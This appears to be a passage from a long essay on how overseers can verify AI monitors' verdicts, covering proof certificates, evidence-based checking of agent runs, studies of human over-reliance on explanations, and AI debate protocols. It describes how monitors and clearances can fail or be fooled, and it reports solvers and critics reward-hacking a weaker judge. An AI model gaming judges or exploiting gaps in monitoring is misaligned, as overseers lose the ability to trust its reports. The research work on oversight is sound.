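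Each repeat of the test with fresh random bits halves the chance of error, so after 20 rounds it is below one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

If only one of C's 100 million entries is wrong, a spot-check that recomputes one random entry has a 1 in 100 million chance of finding it. Freivalds' test has at least a one-half chance of detecting an error, however few entries are wrong, because it uses every entry of C in the comparison.

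### The PCP theorem and ordinary logs

In 1992 computer scientists extended this idea from matrix products to proofs in general. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof") came from Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and from Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy. It grew out of research on interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover over several rounds. They proved that any claim with a proof that a computer can check in a reasonable (polynomial) time also has a proof in another format, which a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is true, the right proof always passes. If the claim is false, any supposed proof passes at most half the time. As with Freivalds' test, repetition makes the error as small as the overseer likes. Johan Håstad later reduced the number of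 bits per test to three, though his test has a slightly higher error rate and a tiny chance of rejecting a correct proof.

This works because the new format spreads every error widely. For example, 1,000 numbers can be encoded by finding the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through them and writing down its values at 100,000 points. Changing even one of the original numbers gives a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 999 can agree at no more than 999 points, so over 99% of the 100,000 values change, and a single random comparison would almost certainly reveal the difference. The checker in the theorem has no correct copy to compare against, so it uses further random tests to confirm that the values come from such a polynomial and satisfy the conditions of the proof.

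An ordinary log lacks this property. If one of 100,000 logged actions is a violation, it affects only its own entry, so a small random sample of entries will almost certainly miss it.

Encoding the log as a polynomial would reveal whether somebody had altered it afterwards, but it would not solve this problem, because a truthful log of a harmful session is still a valid log. The theorem applies to proofs of a precise claim. A false claim has no valid proof, so any attempted proof must contain errors that the encoding can spread. To apply the theorem to a clearance, an overseer would first have to define "no violation" precisely enough for a program to decide it.

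Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes doing this for agents' actions. An agent would have to attach a short cryptographic proof that its action satisfies a formal policy, and the recipient could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating the computation. The first step is to turn the policy into arithmetic that gives zero when the action complies and a positive number when it doesn't. Suppose that a payment p must equal the invoice q, and that the approver's number u must be 7 or 12. This becomes

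(p − q)² + (u − 7)²(u − 12)² = 0

A sum of squares expresses "and" because it is zero only if both terms are zero. A product expresses "or" because it is zero if either factor is zero. Gabbay's proposal is an outline with small worked examples, so it isn't yet known what resources it would need to run on real agents. It also seems to suit rules about invoices much better than a rule such as "do nothing the user would object to".

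### The statement gap

Gabbay notes that a valid certificate doesn't show that the formal policy is the right policy. The statement gap is the difference between what a certificate proves and what the overseer wanted to know.

Philipp found that a solver called Sundance could give a wrong answer with a valid proof. Solvers let users add a condition temporarily and then withdraw it. In one test, the input added the condition x = 1, withdrew it, and then added x = 2, which has a solution. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and answered that there was no solution. It attached a proof that x can't be both 1 and 2, and a verified checker accepted it because the proof is valid, even though the input no longer required x = 1. A checker can prevent this error by reading the original input itself and confirming that the proof is about that input.

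*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system whose proofs cover its calculations but not the scores that go into them. The system breaks a patent claim into its elements, and a machine-learning model scores how well a product matches each one. Software combines the scores into an overall coverage figure, and Lean, a proof assistant widely used in mathematics, checks a proof that the combination is correct. In a simplified version, if four equally important elements score 95%, 90%, 90% and 85%, the proof shows that they combine to 90% coverage. If the product lacks the fourth element, it doesn't literally infringe the claim, but the proof is still valid because it takes the scores as given. Koomullil acknowledges this limit, comparing the system to a verified calculator that guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures the user enters.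 The only demonstration uses an invented patent claim, so there is no court ruling to compare the result with.

A monitor that gives suspicion scores could easily come with the same kind of certificate. A company could prove that a session scored 3, that the threshold was 5, and that the clearance followed from those numbers. With the techniques behind the PCP theorem, it could in principle even prove that the score came from the approved model running on the complete log. These proofs would guard against tampering, but they wouldn't show that a score of 3 was right. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) makes the general point, for computer-assisted mathematics, that the weakest indispensable link determines how far anyone should rely on a result.

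A recent dispute in mathematics shows how much the statement matters. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that four weeks later mathematicians were still disputing one of them, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. Critics said that the objects it constructs lack a property that the conjecture requires. The formal statement includes that property and, according to the paper, uses its standard definition. If that is right, the machine check already rules out this flaw, and any remaining doubt must concern the other definitions. The statement is only 223 lines long, but it introduces 22 definitions of its own, and judging them takes an expert in that field who also reads Lean.

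In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the proof and the statement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is much longer than anything in the August release, but its statement was much easier to judge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof was of that version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

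Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can close the statement gap completely. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, and then somebody has to judge whether the second one captures the original question. They take the argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it about computer programs in 1988. It seems right that a person has to make the final judgment, but the Riemann case shows that people can make it in advance and reuse the result. This suits monitoring well, since one rule about production databases could cover thousands of clearances, provided somebody can formalise the rule. For a verdict such as "the agent acted against the user's intent", there is currently no formal statement to prove, so a monitor can attach only evidence that falls short of a proof.

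### What people still have to read

Checking a certificate by machine doesn't remove all the reading. Suppose a clearance comes with a proof that no command in a session wrote to a production database. Before relying on it, somebody has to read:

- the statement, which may be weaker than it looks. "Every deletion had a manager who approved it" and "one manager approved every deletion" differ only in the order of two phrases;
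- the definitions, such as the list of servers that count as production databases. If someone has left a new server off the list, the agent can wipe it and the proof will still be valid;
- the assumptions, for example that the log is complete. A proof about the log establishes nothing about a command that never reached it.

Careful people can miss errors in the statement. Kallel and El Louadi cite one from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. One bound in it contains a constant that can differ between arrangements of spheres, but the intended claim needed a single constant for all of them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), on a large AI-assisted proof in quantum computing, includes a procedure for auditing statements for such changes, extra assumptions and weakened conclusions.

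Software can do some of this work. Lean's core program accepts proofs that contain "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Koomullil's system therefore also lists every unproved principle a proof relies on, and rejects the proof if any of them is not one of Lean's three standard axioms. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, goes further and reports which of the stated assumptions the proof uses. People still have to judge whether those assumptions hold.

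The part that people must read is usually a small fraction of the whole. In Philipp's project, people are responsible for about 5,100 lines of specifications, compared with roughly 132,000 lines of proofs and code. In OpenAI's August release, Kallel and El Louadi measured 55.6 kilobytes of statements and 20.6 megabytes of proofs, a ratio of 1 to 379. However, those statements contained 218 custom definitions, many for ideas that Mathlib already defines. A longer text built from familiar definitions would have been easier to audit.

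Those few lines can take several attempts to get right. One specification in Philipp's project went through six reviews, and four of those reviews found faults, although the automatic checks passed every time. The reviewers were mostly AI agents from the same model family as the authors. Philipp accepts that such reviewers may share the authors' mistakes. This matters more for specifications than for proofs, which separate programs check. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) makes reviewing statements a separate stage. Its reviewers compared each definition and statement with the mathematical sources and kept the final statements apart from the proofs, so people could judge what an agent had been asked to prove without following its work.

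### Proofs that nobody can survey

Some philosophers would object to relying on any proof that nobody has read. This objection became pressing in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof depended on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, far more than anyone could verify by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem as proved changes what we mean by a proof. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning they can go through all of it and see for themselves that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this for the four-colour theorem. Belief in it rests partly on the output of a program run on a computer, which is evidence from something like an experiment.

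Tymoczko illustrated the worry with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many important results and later announces more without proof. The other mathematicians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko argued that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, but differs in that we have evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, a computer gives mathematicians a new way to check proofs and leaves the idea of a proof unchanged. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that ordinary mathematics already contains the empirical element, because anyone who accepts the result of a long hand calculation trusts that the person who did it made no mistakes.

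An overseer can ask whether a check gives good reason to believe a verdict without settling what "proof" means. If a monitor gives only a verdict, the overseer has to rely on the monitor's track record, much as it would with Simon. If the monitor also gives a certificate, anyone can run a checker on it, including people who distrust the monitor. Checkers are also easier to test than monitors, because testers can use proofs they know are bad. Philipp's two checkers for satisfiability proofs rejected all of about 3,200 false or damaged proofs.

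Checkers could still share a bug, just as monitors share mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The Riemann proof had stronger protection, because two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. One of these two accepted the proof in just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

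Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection, also in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read, simplify, teach and use it, and that nobody does this with long mechanical proofs about software. As an argument against machine checking, this looks weak today. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) reasonably says that reading all of its about 1.9 million lines would be neither realistic nor a meaningful test.

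Kallel and El Louadi keep one part of the objection that does apply to monitors. Someone who reads a proof line by line also notices whether the statement makes sense. A person working through a clearance by hand might wonder why the list of production databases has only three entries. When a machine does the checking, nobody has that chance unless the company assigns someone to read the statement. OpenAI listed the review status of its August release as "agent-reviewed".

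## Verdicts that come with evidence but no proof

Most verdicts on agents, such as "the agent fixed the bug", have no formal statement to prove, but a monitor can still offer more than a score. It can work out which facts would settle the question, check them, and save each check as replayable evidence, which others can run again. This evidence doesn't prove the verdict, because the monitor may have chosen the wrong checks, but reviewing it takes much less time than reviewing a whole session.

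### Turning a run into checks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that works this way. It rules on whether an agent has done its task correctly, but the same method could presumably serve a monitor that looks for violations. In one of the test tasks, an agent has to rank the documents in a file by their similarity to a query, using a specified version of a software package, and write the fifth-ranked document to a result file. When the agent has finished, the system does the following:

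1. A model breaks the run into separate claims, such as "the agent used the right version", and notes which claims depend on which. Software adds an entry for every recorded tool call, so that claims about what happened refer to the log and not to the agent's summary.
2. A model lists what the finished work must satisfy. It sees only the task and a description of the files from before the agent started.
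3. A model acting as critic looks for situations in which every requirement is met but the work is wrong, or the work is right but fails a requirement.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it and saves the output, and a third reviews whether the check was suitable and properly carried out.
5. An ordinary program applies fixed rules to the results and computes the verdict.

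The model that lists the requirements never sees the agent's account, because that account can make the task look narrower than it was. If the agent reports that all the supplied tests pass, a monitor that starts there may check only the tests, even though the user asked for more. A faulty step in the agent's argument also doesn't count against the finished work, since an agent can reach a correct result through bad reasoning.

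Sun and colleagues call the saved record a certificate, although no simple checker can confirm the verdict from it.

### The log and the delivered result

The system distinguishes between evidence from the record (the log of what the agent did) and evidence from the delivered result (the files the agent left behind). A log can show that a backup command finished without errors, but only opening the backup shows that it contains the data. In the ranking task, the log may show that the agent's script put document 14 in fifth place. To check whether document 14 belongs there, the monitor has to recompute the ranking from the original data.

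The log is good evidence of which commands the agent ran. It is poor evidence that the work is correct, because the agent's computation may have been wrong or a later step may have changed the file. If a requirement concerns the delivered result, the rules therefore don't accept evidence from the log for it. The final verdict also depends on what kind of evidence the checks produced:

| Results of the required checks | Verdict |
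|---|---|
| At least one conclusively fails | Refuted |
| None fails, but at least one crashes, times out or doesn't survive review | Unverified |
| Some can't run in the saved environment and the rest pass | Partial |
| All pass, but only on evidence from the log | Unverified |
| All pass, some on limited evidence | Supported |
| All pass on conclusive evidence | Verified |

A missing check never counts as a pass. If it did, a monitor whose tools had all broken down would clear everything. This rule leaves some verdicts inconclusive, and a company that uses it has to decide who handles them.

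### The test on Terminal-Bench

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each task they had recordings of five runs, which the benchmark had already graded. They replayed the commands to rebuild the files each run left behind, and the system had to pick the best run without seeing the grades. All five runs were correct in 50 tasks and none was correct in 3, so the choice mattered only in the other 36.

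| Method of choosing a run | Correct choices, 36 mixed tasks | Correct choices, all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores the transcripts (same model as below) | 24 | 74 |
| A model scores the transcripts (best published result) | about 28 | about 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 30 | 80 |

When both methods used the same model, checking evidence led to a correct choice in six more tasks than scoring did. The lead over the best published scoring result is only about two tasks, which could easily be chance. The comparison also favours Agent-as-a-Verifier a little, because a task counts as a success if any of the runs tied for first place is correct. A short list of possible verdicts makes such ties more likely. Agent-as-a-Verifier also uses far more computation. It takes tens of minutes to check one run, while scoring takes seconds and the agent takes about three minutes to do the task itself.

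The evidence is more useful to a reviewer than these accuracy figures suggest. Of 180 scores from the scoring method, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so many choices depended on differences of a few hundredths. The saved checks can show exactly what was wrong with a run, which the scores could not. One task asked for a fast program that takes a matrix A and finds a number λ and a vector v such that Av = λv, within a small tolerance. One agent's program passed the benchmark's tests, but Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and saved one on which the program fails, with rows (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³) and (−0.53, 0.93). For this matrix, the program returned v = (−1, 0) and a λ of about −5.4 × 10²³. The second entry of Av is 0.53, while the second entry of λv is 0.

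Anyone can confirm this flag with a little multiplication, without knowing how the monitor found the matrix. The benchmark's correctness tests had missed the error because they used only one matrix of each size.

### What still depends on a model's judgement

A program computes the verdict, but models interpret the task, choose the checks and review the evidence. The six mixed tasks in which the system chose wrongly show how this can fail. In two, it verified a faulty run by checking it against files that the agent had produced. In two more, it rejected the only correct run because it read the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

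The monitor also verified a run of the ranking task in which the agent had delivered the wrong document. It had compared the result with the ranking in the agent's own log, which contained the same mistake. The fixed rules can't prevent this, because a model decides which requirements need evidence from the delivered result. When Sun and colleagues repeated the check with a stronger model, the verdict was "partial" instead of "verified". But the stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Both models accepted a database recovery after checking it against the database the agent had repaired, and both rejected a correct program because it loaded a standard module that the task didn't mention.

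Checks against the agent's own work could become more common. Carlucci and colleagues point out that agents add tests and documentation to a company's code, which later agents and reviewers use to judge what is normal. A monitor that runs the existing tests may then be comparing one agent's work with another agent's idea of what is correct.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose safeguards for checking AI-produced research that would suit monitors too. They start from the premise that a passing check certifies only what was run, so the statement gap exists even without a formal statement. They would fix the list of claims before any check runs, so that nobody can replace a claim with an easier one. If a claim could be true on one reading and false on another, they would check both. They would also change one detail that should matter and run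 the check again. Suppose a monitor says it has confirmed the contents of the ranking task's result file. If the check still passes after someone puts a different document in the file, it wasn't testing the contents. A reviewer can make this change and rerun the check without understanding how the monitor chose it. Eigner and colleagues have demonstrated their framework only on a small example with two claims, so there is no measure yet of how many errors it would catch.

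### When an explanation helps

Monitors often attach an explanation to a verdict, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence. An explanation gives reasons for the verdict, but it is evidence only if a reader can use it to check whether the verdict is right. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that only explanations of this kind improve a person's decision about a particular case.

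In the main example, an AI system says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. If the system only describes how it searched, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because another path might work even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

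The same type of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't settle whether the review is favourable, because the writer may later call the film terrible. Similarly, a few quoted commands can support a monitor's decision to flag activity but not to clear it, because the commands it didn't quote may be harmful.

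Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier experiments to see whether people given AI advice and explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People given explanations did better in all five experiments where the explanation let them verify the answer. They did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores gave the same benefit without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and it isn't always obvious whether an explanation allows verification.

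Fok and Weld also think that when an overseer is judging a single case, being able to verify a monitor's rationale matters more than whether it is faithful. Researchers often want faithful explanations, which describe how the model really reached its answer. But if a monitor flags a session and quotes the command that deleted a database, a reviewer can confirm that the flag is right even if something else in the session triggered it. Faithfulness is still useful for predicting how the monitor will rule on other cases.

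### Experiments on over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied it among people who couldn't check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, each with an AI-generated answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants were paid extra for judging correctly, and each of five groups saw different supporting material:

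| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for reasoning text. Reasoning text seems to have helped somewhat, since it raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven percentage points could be chance.

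Source material seems to help people more than a written argument when they can use it to check the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of why the answer was right. People with the paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and about as accurate. People with the explanations were also faster, but they missed more errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be better for more complex questions.

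*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while clickable sources made them less likely to. But people have to look at the sources to check anything, and in earlier studies they clicked on links only 10 to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put two source documents in the same window as the AI system's verdict on a claim. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim.

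In this setting, explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants accepted 32% or 39% of wrong verdicts with an explanation, depending on its type, and 36% without one. But they opened every document only 55 to 57% of the time with an explanation, compared with 83% without one. An overseer who wants people to read the evidence should probably put it beside the verdict and keep the explanation short or leave it out.

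### A trial with court cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of cited evidence in realistic professional work. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued when the other party doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt-collection cases, and its attorneys have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements.

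The researchers built an assistant that says whether a case meets each requirement. A model first selects quotes and tables from the filings. Software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find, and the model bases its recommendation on the rest. This prevents invented quotations, though the model can still select a misleading one. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the quote or table highlighted on the original page.

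In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and compared their decisions with the majority view of three trained annotators. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by 25.9%. The gains were largest where reviewers had to search many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment.

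Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. The published rates imply that these fell from about 144 to 76, while missed defects fell from about 22 to 14 out of 89. Both groups found only half of the six defects that involved whether the company suing could document that it owned the debt, a question that takes more reasoning.

Reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Following it also led them to make some errors that unassisted reviewers avoided, but this affected few cases, and the benefit from correct recommendations was larger. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and reviewers working with it did only about one percentage point better, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The trial is therefore better evidence that cited recommendations help reviewers than that reviewers can correct a good AI system. It also doesn't show how much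 of the gain came from the citations, because it only compared reviewers with and without the assistant. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether reviewers check the citations less often as they get used to the assistant.

### Reading the agent's account first

Evidence can also lose its value if reviewers have already accepted the agent's version of events. Carlucci and colleagues attribute code reviewers' tendency to go along with an agent's account to the agent submitting its explanation together with its changes, so that reviewers read the explanation before the code or alongside it. They argue that more time wouldn't solve the problem, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account.

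Carlucci and colleagues inferred this hazard from public descriptions of how companies work, and they say nobody has confirmed how strong it is in practice. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that human responses and acceptance rates differ between coding agents that describe their changes differently. The agents also worked on different tasks in different projects, so the descriptions may not be the cause.

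*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though from a different task. People answered questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped them when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, showed no such difference. A company could review flags the same way, by asking a reviewer "Did anyone approve this deletion?" and showing the log before the agent's account or the monitor's verdict.

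In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. But what people report may differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a code revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it, while more complex code made them accept more incorrect revisions. They recommend that review tools separate the claims a model has generated from the evidence a person has validated. A monitor's report would then keep the agent's account apart from the results of the checks, and mark which results a person has confirmed.

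## Cross-examination between two AI systems before a human judge

In cross-examination, one AI system writes out every step behind a verdict, a second system picks one step to dispute, and a human judge checks only that step. The judge rejects the verdict if the step is wrong and accepts it otherwise. The second system picks the step because evidence helps only if someone checks the right part of it, and a monitor that picks its own checks can pick badly.

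Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has won. Beth Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination in 2020.

The method seems well suited to clearances, which a reviewer can't confirm from a single line of the log. Suppose a monitor clears a session of 4,000 actions and gives a reason for each. Its reason for action 2,317 is that the command deletes files only on a test server. The opposing system replies that this server went into production last week. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up that server, without reading the other 3,999 actions.

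### One step out of a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much the judge has to read. They start with a calculation made of simple gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The procedure is:

1. The first system writes down the output of every gate. The last output is its answer.
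2. The opponent accepts the answer or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

Suppose the inputs are x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1. Gate 1 computes x AND y, which is 0. Gate 2 computes y OR z, which is 1. Gate 3 computes gate 1 AND gate 2, so the right answer is 0. To claim 1, the first system can write 1 for gate 3, but then gate 3 is wrong, because 0 AND 1 is 0. It can fix that by writing 1 for gate 1 as well, but then gate 1 is wrong. A wrong answer always leaves at least one wrong gate, and the judge can check any gate without looking at the rest.

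Naming one gate in a circuit of a million takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The gate's claimed output and two inputs add 3 more, so the judge reads 23 bits. In general, the judge reads log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, rounded up, or 33 bits for a billion gates. Only the judge saves work, since the first system still has to write out a million values and the opponent has to search them for a mistake.

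Brown-Cohen and colleagues then extended the result to every problem that efficient debate can decide. These problems make up roughly the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A typical example is working out who can force a win in a board game of limited length. The number of possible lines of play may be astronomical, but the computer needs to remember only one at a time.

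For every such problem, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own calculation. After an ordinary debate, the first system writes out the calculation a judge would use to decide the winner. The opponent disputes one step, and the real judge checks that step. If the judge's calculation on a million-bit input has a trillion steps, the judge reads 43 bits. When the answer depends on all million bits of the input, no method lets the judge read fewer than 20.

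The PCP theorem requires checking even fewer bits, but it fails when some steps are questions to a person. Competition between two systems still works in that case, which is the main theoretical reason for having an opponent.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. To use the method on real verdicts, a company needs an opponent that can find the faulty step and has a reason to point it out. It also needs an argument that splits into steps small enough to check, and a person who judges the disputed step correctly.

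### An opponent that finds the error

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. The objection applies here because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and if the monitor and its opponent overlook the same step, the judge never sees it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested what abilities an opponent needs. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.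 In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could compare a critic with its judge on cases with known answers before relying on the critic.

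The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution corresponds to clearing a violation in monitoring. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. Using just one critique may therefore be close to the best version of the method, at least when the judge can see the whole problem.

A capable opponent also needs the right incentive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. The model earned a reward as solver when a weaker model judged its solution correct, and as critic when that judge rejected the solution. The training never used the correct answers.

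Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly.

But the critic was rewarded for winning, whether or not it was right. In early runs its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with a 150-word limit, which also prevented some useful explanation. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. One advantage of strict cross-examination over open debate is that limiting an opponent to naming one step leaves it less room to win by writing more.

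### Steps on which people disagree

A gate is right or wrong, but many steps in a real argument call for judgement, and people judge them differently. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats such a step as a question that people answer yes to with some probability.

One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the first system states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75%. If the opponent disputes that number, the judge asks many people whether that study is flawed, and nobody has to review the others. The first system wins if close to 75% of them say it is, and otherwise the opponent wins.

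The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs only moderately more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work needn't grow with the length of the argument if the argument is stable.

Stability matters because small errors at many steps can add up. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question, the stability condition requires the probability of the final conclusion to shift by less than K × δ, for some number K. K is about 1 for a conclusion that rests on one judgement, but it can be about 4,000 for a clearance that holds only if 4,000 near-certain judgements are all correct.

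The proof allows the judge 192 d² ln 100 human answers on the disputed step, where d = 150K. At K = 1, d is 150 and the formula gives

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers.

This number is large enough for the proof to work, but it isn't an estimate of how many answers a real dispute would need. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, which, according to the paper, are the ones to trust in case of doubt. The number is so large mostly because the proof requires precision. At K = 1, the judge rejects a stated probability that is off by 1/600 or more. About 100 answers would measure the share to within ten percentage points, which is enough to expose a gross misstatement, but the theorem would no longer apply.

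The number of answers grows with K², which is harder to avoid than the constants. For a clearance with a K of 4,000, the formula gives 16 million times as many answers as for K = 1. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that draw on a lot of overlapping evidence much better than clearances that depend on thousands of separate judgement calls. Disputes of fact, such as whether a server is in production, don't need repeated human answers.

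The protocol also treats the typical human answer as correct. If most people misjudge a step, the side that predicts their mistake wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open, so the protocol's reliability depends on how well people judge disputes in practice.

### How well people judge debates

In most experiments, people read a whole debate and choose a winner, which leaves more room for persuasion than checking one step would. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the mixed results so far. Short debates didn't help judges in the first studies, but later debates did when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. When debaters lack such an advantage, judges haven't consistently done better with a debate than on their own.

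Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people, each of whom judged one debate about a little-known scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI system argued for one statement, which was false as often as true, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

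Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with its accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3 points.

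Companies might use a weaker model as the judge to save human time. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. In most settings, debate gave the model judges no gain comparable to people's. In the COVID-19 study, however, models that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, better than the people did.

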